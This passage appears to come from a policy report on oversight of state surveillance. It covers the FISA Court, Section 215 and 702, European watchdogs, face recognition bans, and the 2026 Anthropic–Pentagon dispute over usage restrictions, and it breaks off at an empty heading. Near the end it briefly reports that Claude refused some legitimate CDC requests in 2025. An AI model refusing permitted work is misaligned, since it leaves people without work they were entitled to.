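Congress is the most powerful of these American bodies because it can stop a programme by changing the law or refusing to fund it. But its committees can't do either alone, and it is hard to assemble majorities in both houses to act against a secret programme. Congress has tried to rely less on briefings by giving some members access to FISA Court proceedings under the 2024 law that reformed Section 702. The Volokh Conspiracy notes continuing disputes over the Justice Department's limits on that access.

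### Outside lawyers in the FISA Court

The FISA Court can stop surveillance, and the president can't dismiss its judges. Its weakness is limited access to information, since it usually hears only from the government. Donohue writes that the court has to police officials who make technical errors, leave out critical information and misrepresent facts. In 2009, for example, the court learned that the NSA had emailed search results to a list of 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had completed the required training.

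In 2015 Congress created a panel of outside lawyers, called amici curiae ("friends of the court"), to address new or important questions. They have security clearances and can argue against the government. They took part in the 2018 case in which the court found the FBI's search rules unlawful, and in the case that led it to refuse a surveillance technique in January 2025.

Their best-documented recent success concerns border vetting. The 2024 law let agencies search Section 702 data for information about foreigners who want to travel to the United States, without any grounds for suspecting them. Goitein warned that these searches could also bring up Americans' messages. An amicus alerted the court to the danger that vetting would reveal Americans' identities, and the court's review led to a limit. When a border agency asks about a traveller, the NSA generally passes on information about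 an American only if it is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking. The NSA must also reasonably believe the information contains significant foreign intelligence.

The Volokh Conspiracy questions whether this rule goes too far. If a traveller has links to an American drug smuggler, a border officer might want the smuggler's name even if it has little intelligence value. Congress may have intended officers to get such names, and the privacy board's staff also doubted whether agencies were fully carrying out Congress's wishes. These objections are reasonable, but they also suggest that the amicus had a real effect, because critics would be unlikely to complain about a limit that agencies could ignore.

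The 2024 law expanded the amici's role to include commenting on the yearly Section 702 certifications, but Goitein says it also narrowed the issues they may address and favoured former government personnel in choosing them. Government experience helps a lawyer understand a secret programme, but it may also make the lawyer more sympathetic to it. Amici have no independent right to appeal.

### The removals of 2025

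On 24 January 2025 Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that the eight who later sued had each received the same two-sentence email from the White House, citing "changing priorities". The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal.

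Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law (Government Executive, 2025), but she refused to reinstate the eight fired inspectors general while the case continued because they had not shown irreparable harm. She also said that Trump could lawfully remove them again after 30 days' notice (Spector, Reuters). The notice rule therefore gives Congress time to object, but does little to protect an inspector general if Congress doesn't act.

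The inspectors general's offices still exist, and deputies can continue audits after an inspector general leaves. The Justice Department's inspector general kept the post in January, and the office published its review of the FBI's searches that October. The removals may still discourage other inspectors from starting investigations that could anger the president. Outsiders would struggle to detect that effect because no report would show which investigations were never opened.

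Trump also removed three of the privacy board's members, all Democrats. That left one Republican member and no quorum, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States* (2025). Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law does not expressly require the president to have a reason for removing a member. LeBlanc and Felten argued that Congress had nevertheless explicitly insulated the board from presidential control, according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). They noted that Congress had given members fixed, staggered terms and deleted earlier wording under which members served at the president's "pleasure". The Justice Department replied that Congress would have written a restriction clearly if it had wanted one.

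A trial judge sided with LeBlanc and Felten in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended the ruling that summer (D.C. Circuit, 2025). It later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). In November, James was still urging the appeals court to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

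The privacy board might be able to distinguish itself from the trade commission. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning that the commission "unquestionably exercises executive power" and so must answer to the president. The board issues reports and advice, which arguably involves no such power. But if that argument works, it is because the board can't stop anything. An American watchdog that could halt a surveillance programme would be exercising executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its members. Congress may now have to choose whether any new oversight body outside the courts, including one for AI, is independent or has the power to stop programmes.

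Winning the case would not restore the board's quorum. Felten's time on the board would have ended by January 2026 anyway, and LeBlanc's return would not by itself produce the three members required. Without a quorum, the board can't issue findings as a board or open new investigations, though its staff can continue existing projects, as they did with their April 2026 report on Section 702. At the time of the firings, the board was reviewing airport security's use of facial recognition, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). It had also held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024.

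### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain divides oversight between an inspector and a court. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads the office that inspects agencies and gives the judicial approval that warrants need under the "double lock". The prime minister appoints the commissioner but normally cannot dismiss them unless both houses of Parliament agree. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from the public and can cancel warrants, order agencies to destroy data and award compensation. But people rarely know that an agency has watched them, so many with good grounds for a complaint never make one.

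A failure at MI5, the domestic security service, shows how approval and inspection can reinforce each other. In 2019 MI5 told the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that it had stored intercepted material in a computer system without proper control over who could copy it or when it would be deleted. Fulford found this unlawful. The judges who approved MI5's warrants then required more assurances about how it would handle the data. MI5 needed new warrants, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate, and it tightened its controls.

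The commissioner's inspectors had not found the problem themselves, and MI5 had known about the risks well before reporting them. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law from late 2014, but it declined to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data because doing so could harm national security. A body with the power to stop surveillance may hesitate to use it if that would also end work it considers valuable.

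An earlier tribunal ruling, in 2016, changed much less. It found that British agencies had unlawfully collected bulk records of people's communications for more than a decade, because the public could not have known the rules. The tribunal held that the collection had become lawful under British human rights law in 2015, when the government acknowledged it and published rules for it. The agencies continued collecting the records, but Parliament and the public could at least debate a programme they had not known existed.

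The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, inspects the intelligence agencies after a separate body, the TIB, has cleared their use of intrusive powers. Its staff can search the agencies' systems directly, so they depend less on what officials choose to show them. Parliament nominates the committee's members, which makes it harder for ministers to fill it with allies.

In 2020 the CTIVD found that the agencies were keeping huge datasets, most of them about people of no intelligence interest, beyond the legal time limit. Officials had avoided the limit by declaring entire datasets relevant. The committee recommended deleting the data, but its inspection reports were not binding. Ministers disagreed and issued a regulation that let the agencies keep such data longer.

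The digital rights group Bits of Freedom then complained about the practice to a separate CTIVD department, whose decisions on complaints are binding. In 2022 that department ordered the agencies to destroy five bulk datasets, and ministers accepted the order. The CTIVD had objected to the same practice two years earlier and had seen the same systems, so the complaint probably succeeded because the department's decision was binding.

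The Dutch law that took effect in July 2024 partly reversed the agencies' defeat. It lets them extend the retention of bulk datasets a year at a time, with outside review. It also gives inspectors at the CTIVD, which enforces the retention rule, binding powers over operations under that law.

### Political pressure in Poland

Oversight in Poland was weak before it came under political pressure. Marcin Rojszczak explains in *Privatsphäre*, a collection edited by Straub (2023), that the country had never created a specialised body to supervise surveillance and left the task to the courts. The courts approved more than 95% of surveillance requests, and in 2017 they approved every request from the Internal Security Agency.

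These rates are as ambiguous as the American ones. The courts' review of communications metadata provides better evidence. Police and security services obtained about 1.5 million pieces of data a year from phone and internet companies without a judge's approval, and sent the courts a report every six months. The judges had formal authority to review this access, but in many cases they concluded that the reports did not contain enough information to tell whether the agencies had acted legally.

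The country had no surveillance watchdog, and the government that took office in 2015 weakened the protections that did exist. It removed a rule against using illegally obtained evidence in criminal trials and largely prevented courts from excluding such evidence. Rojszczak calls this an "anti-safeguard" because it rewarded officers for bypassing judges.

Poland's anti-corruption bureau bought Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone. Officials justified such tools as a way to fight crime. In early 2022, the research group Citizen Lab and Amnesty International presented evidence that Pegasus had been used against a leading opposition politician and a lawyer involved in disputes with the government. In 2024, after the government had lost power, the new prosecutor general told parliament that agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022.

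Not all of those 578 cases were improper, and some probably involved serious crime. But the courts had authorised much of this surveillance without understanding how much the software could extract from a phone. Outside researchers uncovered what the judges had missed by examining the phones. Researchers would have less to examine if an agency misused a language model on its own servers, because the people under surveillance would have no infected device.

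### What a clean record can prove

An agency that reports few violations may be following the rules or failing to notice when it breaks them. A rise in reported violations is also ambiguous, because auditors may have started looking harder. The number reported is informative only alongside evidence of how many violations the reporting system misses.

The audit of national security letters suggests a way to check whether an agency that reports few violations is following the rules. Outsiders can take a random sample of the agency's activities, look for violations and count how many the agency had already reported. They could also make deliberately improper requests to test whether the safeguards catch them. If the agency had reported nearly all the violations in the sample, its low total is good evidence of compliance. The method fails when an activity leaves no record, as with the FBI's filter.

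Even a perfect count of violations would miss lawful growth in surveillance. Ralf Poscher and Michael Kilchling, in Straub's collection, propose a "surveillance barometer" to measure the total burden on people in Germany. The idea builds on a 2010 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court said that legislators considering new data-retention duties must take account of all existing data collections. Legal scholars had mostly discussed how to add up the government's powers, but Poscher and Kilchling also want to measure how often officials use them.

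For each type of surveillance, the barometer would combine the number of uses with a score for how intrusive each use is. The score would depend on the purpose, the kind of data, how long the measure lasts, how many people it affects and whether agencies share or delete the results. On a provisional ten-point scale, scores for the same power to obtain phone metadata differed by up to one point between German states because their laws set different conditions.

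The weighting matters because rare and common measures pose different risks. Police seldom hack into a suspect's computer, but it is extremely intrusive when they do. Passenger records reveal less about each person but cover everyone who flies to or from a German airport. Poscher and Kilchling were testing two formulas, one giving more weight to frequency and the other to intrusiveness. The total would depend heavily on the formula chosen, so it may be more useful to track each measure over time. Official checks of bank account details, for instance, rose from an average of 290 a day in 2005 to 3,758 a day in 2018.

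A barometer like this could have revealed the growth of Swedish metadata surveillance or American delayed-notice searches before either became controversial. It would be less reliable for intelligence agencies, which publish few figures, and any errors in their counts would make it less accurate. It could also miss the effects of AI. If an agency used a language model to analyse passenger records it already held, the number of records collected would stay the same even though the agency learned far more from them. Researchers would have to raise the intrusiveness score to reflect this, which they could do only if they knew about the model.

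## Expiry dates, statutory bans and disclosure

Oversight bodies examine how an agency uses its powers. Legislators can also set an expiry date for a power, ban particular uses of it, or require officials to publish how they use it. An expiry date did little to restrain the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records until the public found out about the collection.

### Bulk phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISA Court for orders to obtain business records and other "tangible things". From 2006 the government had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation, such as one into international terrorism. The government argued that records of nearly every call in the country were relevant, because some would reveal terrorists' contacts, which analysts could find only with the whole set. Most readers would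 take "relevant" more narrowly, to mean the records of a suspect or of people close to one.

The NSA had been collecting the records since October 2001 on President Bush's orders. In May 2006 a FISA Court judge accepted the government's argument and approved the programme under Section 215, in effect letting the government reinterpret the statute in secret. The court did not write an opinion explaining this reading of "relevant" until August 2013.

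Phone companies gave the NSA the numbers, time and length of each call, but not its content. Before searching for a number, an analyst needed a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that it was linked to a terrorist group. The analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every phone had 75 contacts and none overlapped, one search would cover more than 420,000 phones. In 2012, the NSA started searches from fewer than 300 numbers.

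The NSA broke the suspicion rule for more than two years. In early 2009 the government admitted that the agency had been checking new records each day against an alert list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the standard.

Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and again in 2011, while the programme was running. Before the second vote, the Justice Department prepared a classified description of the programme for members of Congress. The House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House, so many members voted to renew the power without knowing its main use.

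In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, in a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir". Three months later the Guardian published a FISA Court order, leaked by Edward Snowden, that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records every day.

Two official reviews found that the programme had achieved little. In December 2013 a group appointed by President Obama concluded that the phone records were "not essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could have obtained what they needed with ordinary Section 215 orders. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The programme had arguably identified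 one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, but the board thought the FBI might have found the driver anyway.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection programme, and called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The court did not order the NSA to stop, because the provision was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already debating it. The Senate missed the deadline, and Section 215 lapsed on 1 June. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the provision but banned bulk collection under it after a six-month transition. The FISA Court then let the NSA restart bulk collection for those six months.

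### Over-collection and shutdown

Under the 2015 law, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could get a court order for those of a suspect number and its direct contacts. This power was much narrower, but in 2017 the agency still obtained about 534 million records, counting duplicates, under orders covering 40 targets.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record it had obtained under the new system, because phone companies had sent some records that the NSA had no authority to receive and it could not separate them from the rest. It found more over-collection that October and had suspended the programme by early 2019.

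The privacy board later reported that the narrower programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. The administration said it had weighed the programme's value against its cost and compliance problems, but still asked Congress in August 2019 to make the power permanent, in case the NSA wanted it again.

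Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills that year, but President Trump threatened a veto and Congress did not renew the provision. The FBI could still use it in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

### Messages about a target

Under Section 702, the NSA once collected messages that mentioned a target's email address or phone number but were neither to nor from the target. Officials called this "abouts" collection. The NSA found the messages by scanning internet traffic as it crossed American companies' networks, so it could pick up an email from one American to another. In 2011 the FISA Court found that the scanning brought in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The court approved the practice only after the NSA tightened its rules, including by banning searches for Americans in the scanned material.

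In October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had broken this ban far more often than it had previously disclosed. The judge accused the NSA of an institutional "lack of candor" and granted short extensions instead of renewing the yearly approval as it stood. The NSA gave up abouts collection in April 2017, when the last extension was about to run out. The agency said it would lose some useful messages because it could not yet filter out the ones that mentioned a target without losing others.

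In 2018 Congress required the government to notify it before restarting abouts collection, and in 2024 Congress banned the practice by statute.

### What ended each practice

Public exposure probably did the most to end the bulk collection of phone records. Section 215 already had an expiry date, and a court and two congressional committees oversaw its use, but the programme had continued for seven years before the leak. The leaked order also gave people a way to sue. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could take its case to the appeals court because it was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the order.

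The expiry date became important once people knew about the programme. Because Section 215 was about to lapse, the programme's defenders needed majorities in both chambers to renew it, and they could not get them without accepting the ban. Had there been no expiry date, they could have kept the programme by blocking a bill in just one chamber.

The programme's low value can't explain the timing in 2015, since the programme had been just as unproductive while it was secret. But it probably explains why the NSA shut the programme down in 2019, when no law required it to. The approaching expiry date may have contributed by making officials justify the cost.

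Ending a surveillance programme does not necessarily stop an agency from getting similar information. In 2011, before the leaks, the NSA ended a programme that collected Americans' email records in bulk, and officials cited operational reasons and cost. The New York Times later reported that the agency had found other ways to get similar information, including by collecting it abroad.

Court pressure was decisive in ending the NSA's "abouts" collection. The court's approval expires each year, so the judge could withhold it until the government made a better proposal. The NSA also had a reason to appear cooperative, because Section 702 was due for renewal at the end of 2017.

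### The 2026 lapse of Section 702

The government values Section 702 much more than it valued the phone records. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports the government's figure that Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. The 2026 lapse is therefore a harder test of whether expiry dates work as a safeguard.

Congress had set Section 702 to expire in April 2026, and the White House wanted an 18-month extension without changes. Several House Republicans helped defeat both that plan and a five-year version. The five-year bill had a section on warrants, but critics said the section changed nothing, according to Roll Call. Congress postponed the deadline to 30 April. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that a three-year renewal failed in the Senate that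 day, partly because it included an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency. The House instead voted 261 to 111 for an extension to 12 June. In the Senate debate, recorded in the Congressional Record (2026), Wyden said AI was driving much of the argument and that "new tools require new rules".

By early June the two parties seemed close to a three-year deal on Section 702, with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte was known for using his housing post to attack the president's perceived foes, according to Michigan Public. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was Trump's choice.

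A renewal of the FISA provision failed in the Senate on 5 June. Knox (2026) names the seven Republicans among those who voted against it. The Senate Republican Leader's office blamed the Democrats. On the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) blamed Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass. After more failed votes, the provision lapsed at the end of 12 June.

The immediate cause of the lapse was distrust of one appointee rather than a review of how agencies had used the power. The concern was still reasonable because many of the safeguards on Section 702 depend on the officials who apply them. The deadline may also have prompted Trump to nominate a permanent director. He named Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, the day before the lapse, though Pulte would still serve "for a short while".

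Collection continued because the FISA Court had approved another year of surveillance on 17 March, and Congress had provided that existing orders would stay in force until they expired. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court can still compel companies to comply with existing directives and hold them in contempt if they refuse. Companies also keep their protection from customers' lawsuits, and the Brennan Center says they have "zero incentive to stop cooperating". In a similar case in 2008, the court ruled that it could enforce directives against Yahoo after the 2007 surveillance law had expired.

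For these reasons the campaign group Demand Progress argues that the deadline applied to the statute but not to the programme. Former NSA lawyer Glenn Gerstell agreed that the lapse was no "horrific risk", but thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could have avoided. Companies might have stopped cooperating while a court considered their challenge, even if they were likely to lose.

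The real cut-off is now 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, which it could not get for anything like 350,000 targets. It might also look for another legal authority. On 6 June the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have intelligence agencies identify other ways of collecting the information and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Section 702 grew out of a programme that a president had started without Congress, and its expiry could lead to another such programme.

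### The attempt to renew it through the defence bill

Supporters of Section 702 hope to restore it through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Negotiators from both chambers then had to agree on a final text.

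Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which gave supporters of renewing Section 702 a reason to hurry. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes his warning that "a very different 702" would emerge early the next year. Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, also wanted a renewal in 2026. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, which he said had never felt so close, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

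In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad. More than 25 civil society groups replied on 12 November that adding the renewal during final negotiations would prevent a proper debate and vote on it. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) covered their appeal.

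It was still undecided on 18 November whether the defence bill would include Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reported no decision since 18 November.

### The opinion that the government has not published

The FISA Court approved the programme in March but objected to filtering tools that let analysts find Americans' messages. The public learned of the approval and the objection from the press. The American Prospect (2026) credits a New York Times report of 9 April with revealing that surveillance could continue into 2027 whatever Congress did.

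Sen. Ron Wyden agreed to the 45-day extension in April only after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to the administration that they expected it to release the opinion within 15 days. "The more Americans know about these abuses, the more they demand real reforms," Wyden said in a statement from his office. The letter did not bind the administration, which failed to release the opinion within the 15 days, as Demand Progress complained in May in *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026).

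According to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026), the law requires the government to publish significant FISA Court opinions within 180 days, and the deadline for one opinion was 13 September. Attorney General Todd Blanche had promised to meet it.

On 26 October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law (Starks, *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*, 2026). They asked for an explanation and the names of those responsible by 6 November (VPNLab, *Senators*, 2026). Warner's office said that neither of Clayton's two predecessors had responded to requests for the opinion, but that Warner expected Clayton to release it. EPIC requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October and sued on 24 November, but it was still secret in early December.

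The government may have legitimate reasons to protect parts of the opinion. The opinion describes how analysts search intercepted messages, and the Justice Department is appealing because the ruling blocked some of the tools they use, according to CyberScoop. But the law allows officials to black out sensitive passages or publish a summary, so these reasons do not justify releasing nothing. The government published the previous year's opinion in September 2025, about six months after the court issued it.

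The delay also makes the expiry date a weaker safeguard. Members of Congress can read the opinion in secret, but they can't discuss its details with voters or outside experts before deciding whether to renew the power. The administration is asking for a quick vote while withholding from the public the best available evidence of how agencies have used the programme.

A lawsuit may force publication, though perhaps too late for that vote. EFF sued in 2012 to obtain the FISA Court's 2011 opinion on the NSA's scanning of internet traffic. The government released it a year later, after Snowden's leaks had made the subject public.

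### Bans on face recognition

Unlike an expiry date, which makes legislators decide again, a ban is meant to settle the question. In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition, and Boston, Portland and others followed. San Francisco's ban also covers information that anyone else obtains with the technology, so that officers cannot ask another force to search for them.

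The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the city's ban on facial recognition, though the department said that none had produced a match. In Austin, Texas, where the city had restricted the technology, a neighbouring police force had run at least 13 searches for Austin officers. These numbers are small compared with how many searches a police force might run on its own system. They may be too low, because they come from records that reporters could obtain, and a favour between officers may leave no record.

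New Orleans is a more serious case. The city banned face recognition in 2020, then loosened the ban in 2022 so that police could look for suspects in violent crimes, but required reports to the city council. In 2025 the Post revealed that a private non-profit group, Project NOLA, had been scanning faces live through more than 200 cameras and sending alerts to officers' phones since early 2023. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, some for non-violent offences, but police did not include them in the required reports. The police chief paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

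This mission creep breached the ordinance. The council had permitted searches for particular suspects, but police were receiving the results of continuous scanning of everyone who passed. Because the department did not have to buy or operate the system itself, the council had none of its usual opportunities to notice a new capability. The ordinance still gave reporters and councillors a clear standard for judging the practice afterwards.

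Bans on a technology can also cover too much. San Francisco had to amend its facial recognition ban within months so that city employees could keep phones that unlock by recognising their owner's face. A ban on general-purpose AI models would raise a similar problem, because the function that worries people comes in the same product as many ordinary ones.

The European Union's AI Act bans a particular use of biometric identification rather than the technology itself. Since February 2025, it has prohibited police from using live biometric identification in public places, for example to match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. It makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country that wants these exceptions must pass its own law. A judge or independent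 authority must normally approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

On paper, the EU rule permits more than San Francisco's ban. But it binds police in nearly all of the EU's 27 countries, so they could seldom avoid it by asking a neighbouring force, as Austin's police did. Denmark is not bound by the rule, and Ireland is only partly bound, because both have opt-outs from EU law on policing. The rule's main gap for ordinary policing is that it covers only "live" use, while searches of recorded footage fall under separate, looser rules. The act counts use after a short delay as live, to stop police from evading the ban by waiting, but it does not define "short".

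In March 2025 Hungary's parliament tested the limits set by the EU's AI Act when it banned events such as Budapest Pride and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending would be a minor offence, far less serious than the crimes covered by the act's exceptions. Critics said the plan was illegal under the act, but its legality depended partly on whether police compared the faces live or afterwards.

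The act mostly does not cover intelligence agencies, because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. If police later use such a system to investigate ordinary crime, the act applies to that use, which in principle limits mission creep. But an agency initially decides for itself what counts as national security, and the regulators who enforce the act have no general right to inspect exempt work.

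### Whether expiry dates force review

The campaign group Restore the Fourth (2026) says expiry deadlines have often "stampeded" Congress into renewing FISA powers and postponing reform. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which supports the Section 702 surveillance programme, also wants to end this cycle, but by making Section 702 permanent. It argues that Congress can still amend a permanent law.

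Some evidence supports critics of expiry dates. The Patriot Act set an expiry date for 16 of its surveillance provisions, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Renewing a power can also widen it. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 tightened the rules on FBI searches, but it also expanded the range of companies that must help with surveillance and allowed the vetting of foreign travellers. Once agencies rely on a power, legislators find it hard to dismiss the agencies' warnings about losing it, and a deadline concentrates those warnings into a few weeks.

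Permanent powers have a worse record than expiring ones, at least in the cases with good evidence. Section 213 of the Patriot Act, which allows delayed-notice searches, never had an expiry date, and its use grew for years without Congress having to vote on it again. By contrast, both the 2015 ban on bulk collection of phone records and the 2024 restrictions on FBI searches came in bills that renewed an expiring power. Rep. Jim Himes's office (2026) counts 56 reforms in the 2024 law. Congress could have passed these reforms at any time, but without a deadline it would have had much less reason to.

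Expiry dates seem to work best when the public knows how an agency has used the power and when the activity has to stop if Congress misses the deadline. The public did not know how the government was using Section 215 in 2011, but it did by 2015, when the provision lapsed and the NSA had to stop bulk collection. When Section 702 lapsed in 2026, an important court opinion was still secret and collection could continue for another nine months. The long transition avoids a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also shifts the pressure to compromise onto whoever controls Congress when the court's approval runs out.

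## Limits set by AI companies

A company that supplies an AI model to a government agency can restrict how the agency uses it. Legislatures, courts and watchdogs limit agencies on the public's behalf, but a company does so for its own reasons and usually under a contract that the public can't read. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to give up two such restrictions. Anthropic brought two lawsuits, and federal courts reached opposite results.

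### What a supplier can control on a classified network

A supplier's simplest control is a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that the customer accepts by contract. The supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can log what customers ask, block requests and close accounts.

Few of these controls apply to Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security users. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains that the Pentagon gets Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Once the Pentagon has installed the model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what staff ask it. A monitor gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Lin calls the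 usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only from a contractor, a leak or the press.

Refusals trained into a model still work on a classified network. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The CDC was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The case shows that refusals can stop a government user, including one with a legitimate purpose. Mass surveillance would be harder for a model to recognise, because each step may be only a request to summarise some messages.

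Control over new versions also gives Anthropic some leverage. It has to train a replacement for an installed model rather than update it like ordinary software, and the department and its cloud providers test the replacement before using it. Anthropic could decline to supply the replacement, but the old model would keep running.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself. Those bans were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting,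 and then a contract in July 2025.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he wrote that AI changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

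In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that this second threat treated the company as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

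Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei and written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

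Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

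### The ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. In his announcement, Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written in his assessment that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in a hostile way "through the press". The usage restrictions were two years old by then, and the department had not previously identified them as a supply-chain risk.

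Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's assessment, which warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic could do this, and later told the court that its real concern was what the company might hide in a future version.

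At a July hearing, a government lawyer argued that the Department of War has to trust the supplier of an AI model because it cannot take the model apart and inspect it like a rifle. Anthropic's lawyer replied that no frontier model can be inspected that way, and that a saboteur would promise anything and then commit the sabotage rather than take a public stand on usage restrictions (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*).

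The government also relied on a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The government's lawyer told Lin that no company executive should be questioning how the department uses the technology. But Anthropic can't see how the department uses Claude, so asking a contractor is one of its few ways to check whether the department is following the contract. If the government can treat such a question as a sign of hostility, suppliers have a strong reason not to ask.

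The statute in Lin's case, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. The department had also skipped required steps. It gave Congress no discussion of less drastic measures, and its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not the official negotiating the contract.

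Lin's judgment struck down the designation, Trump's order as agencies had applied it, and Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors. The government conceded that the ban had no basis in statute. The government won on the claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. The ruling did not restore Anthropic's limits on the military, because the Pentagon remained free to replace Claude with a model without such limits.

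### The ruling for the Pentagon

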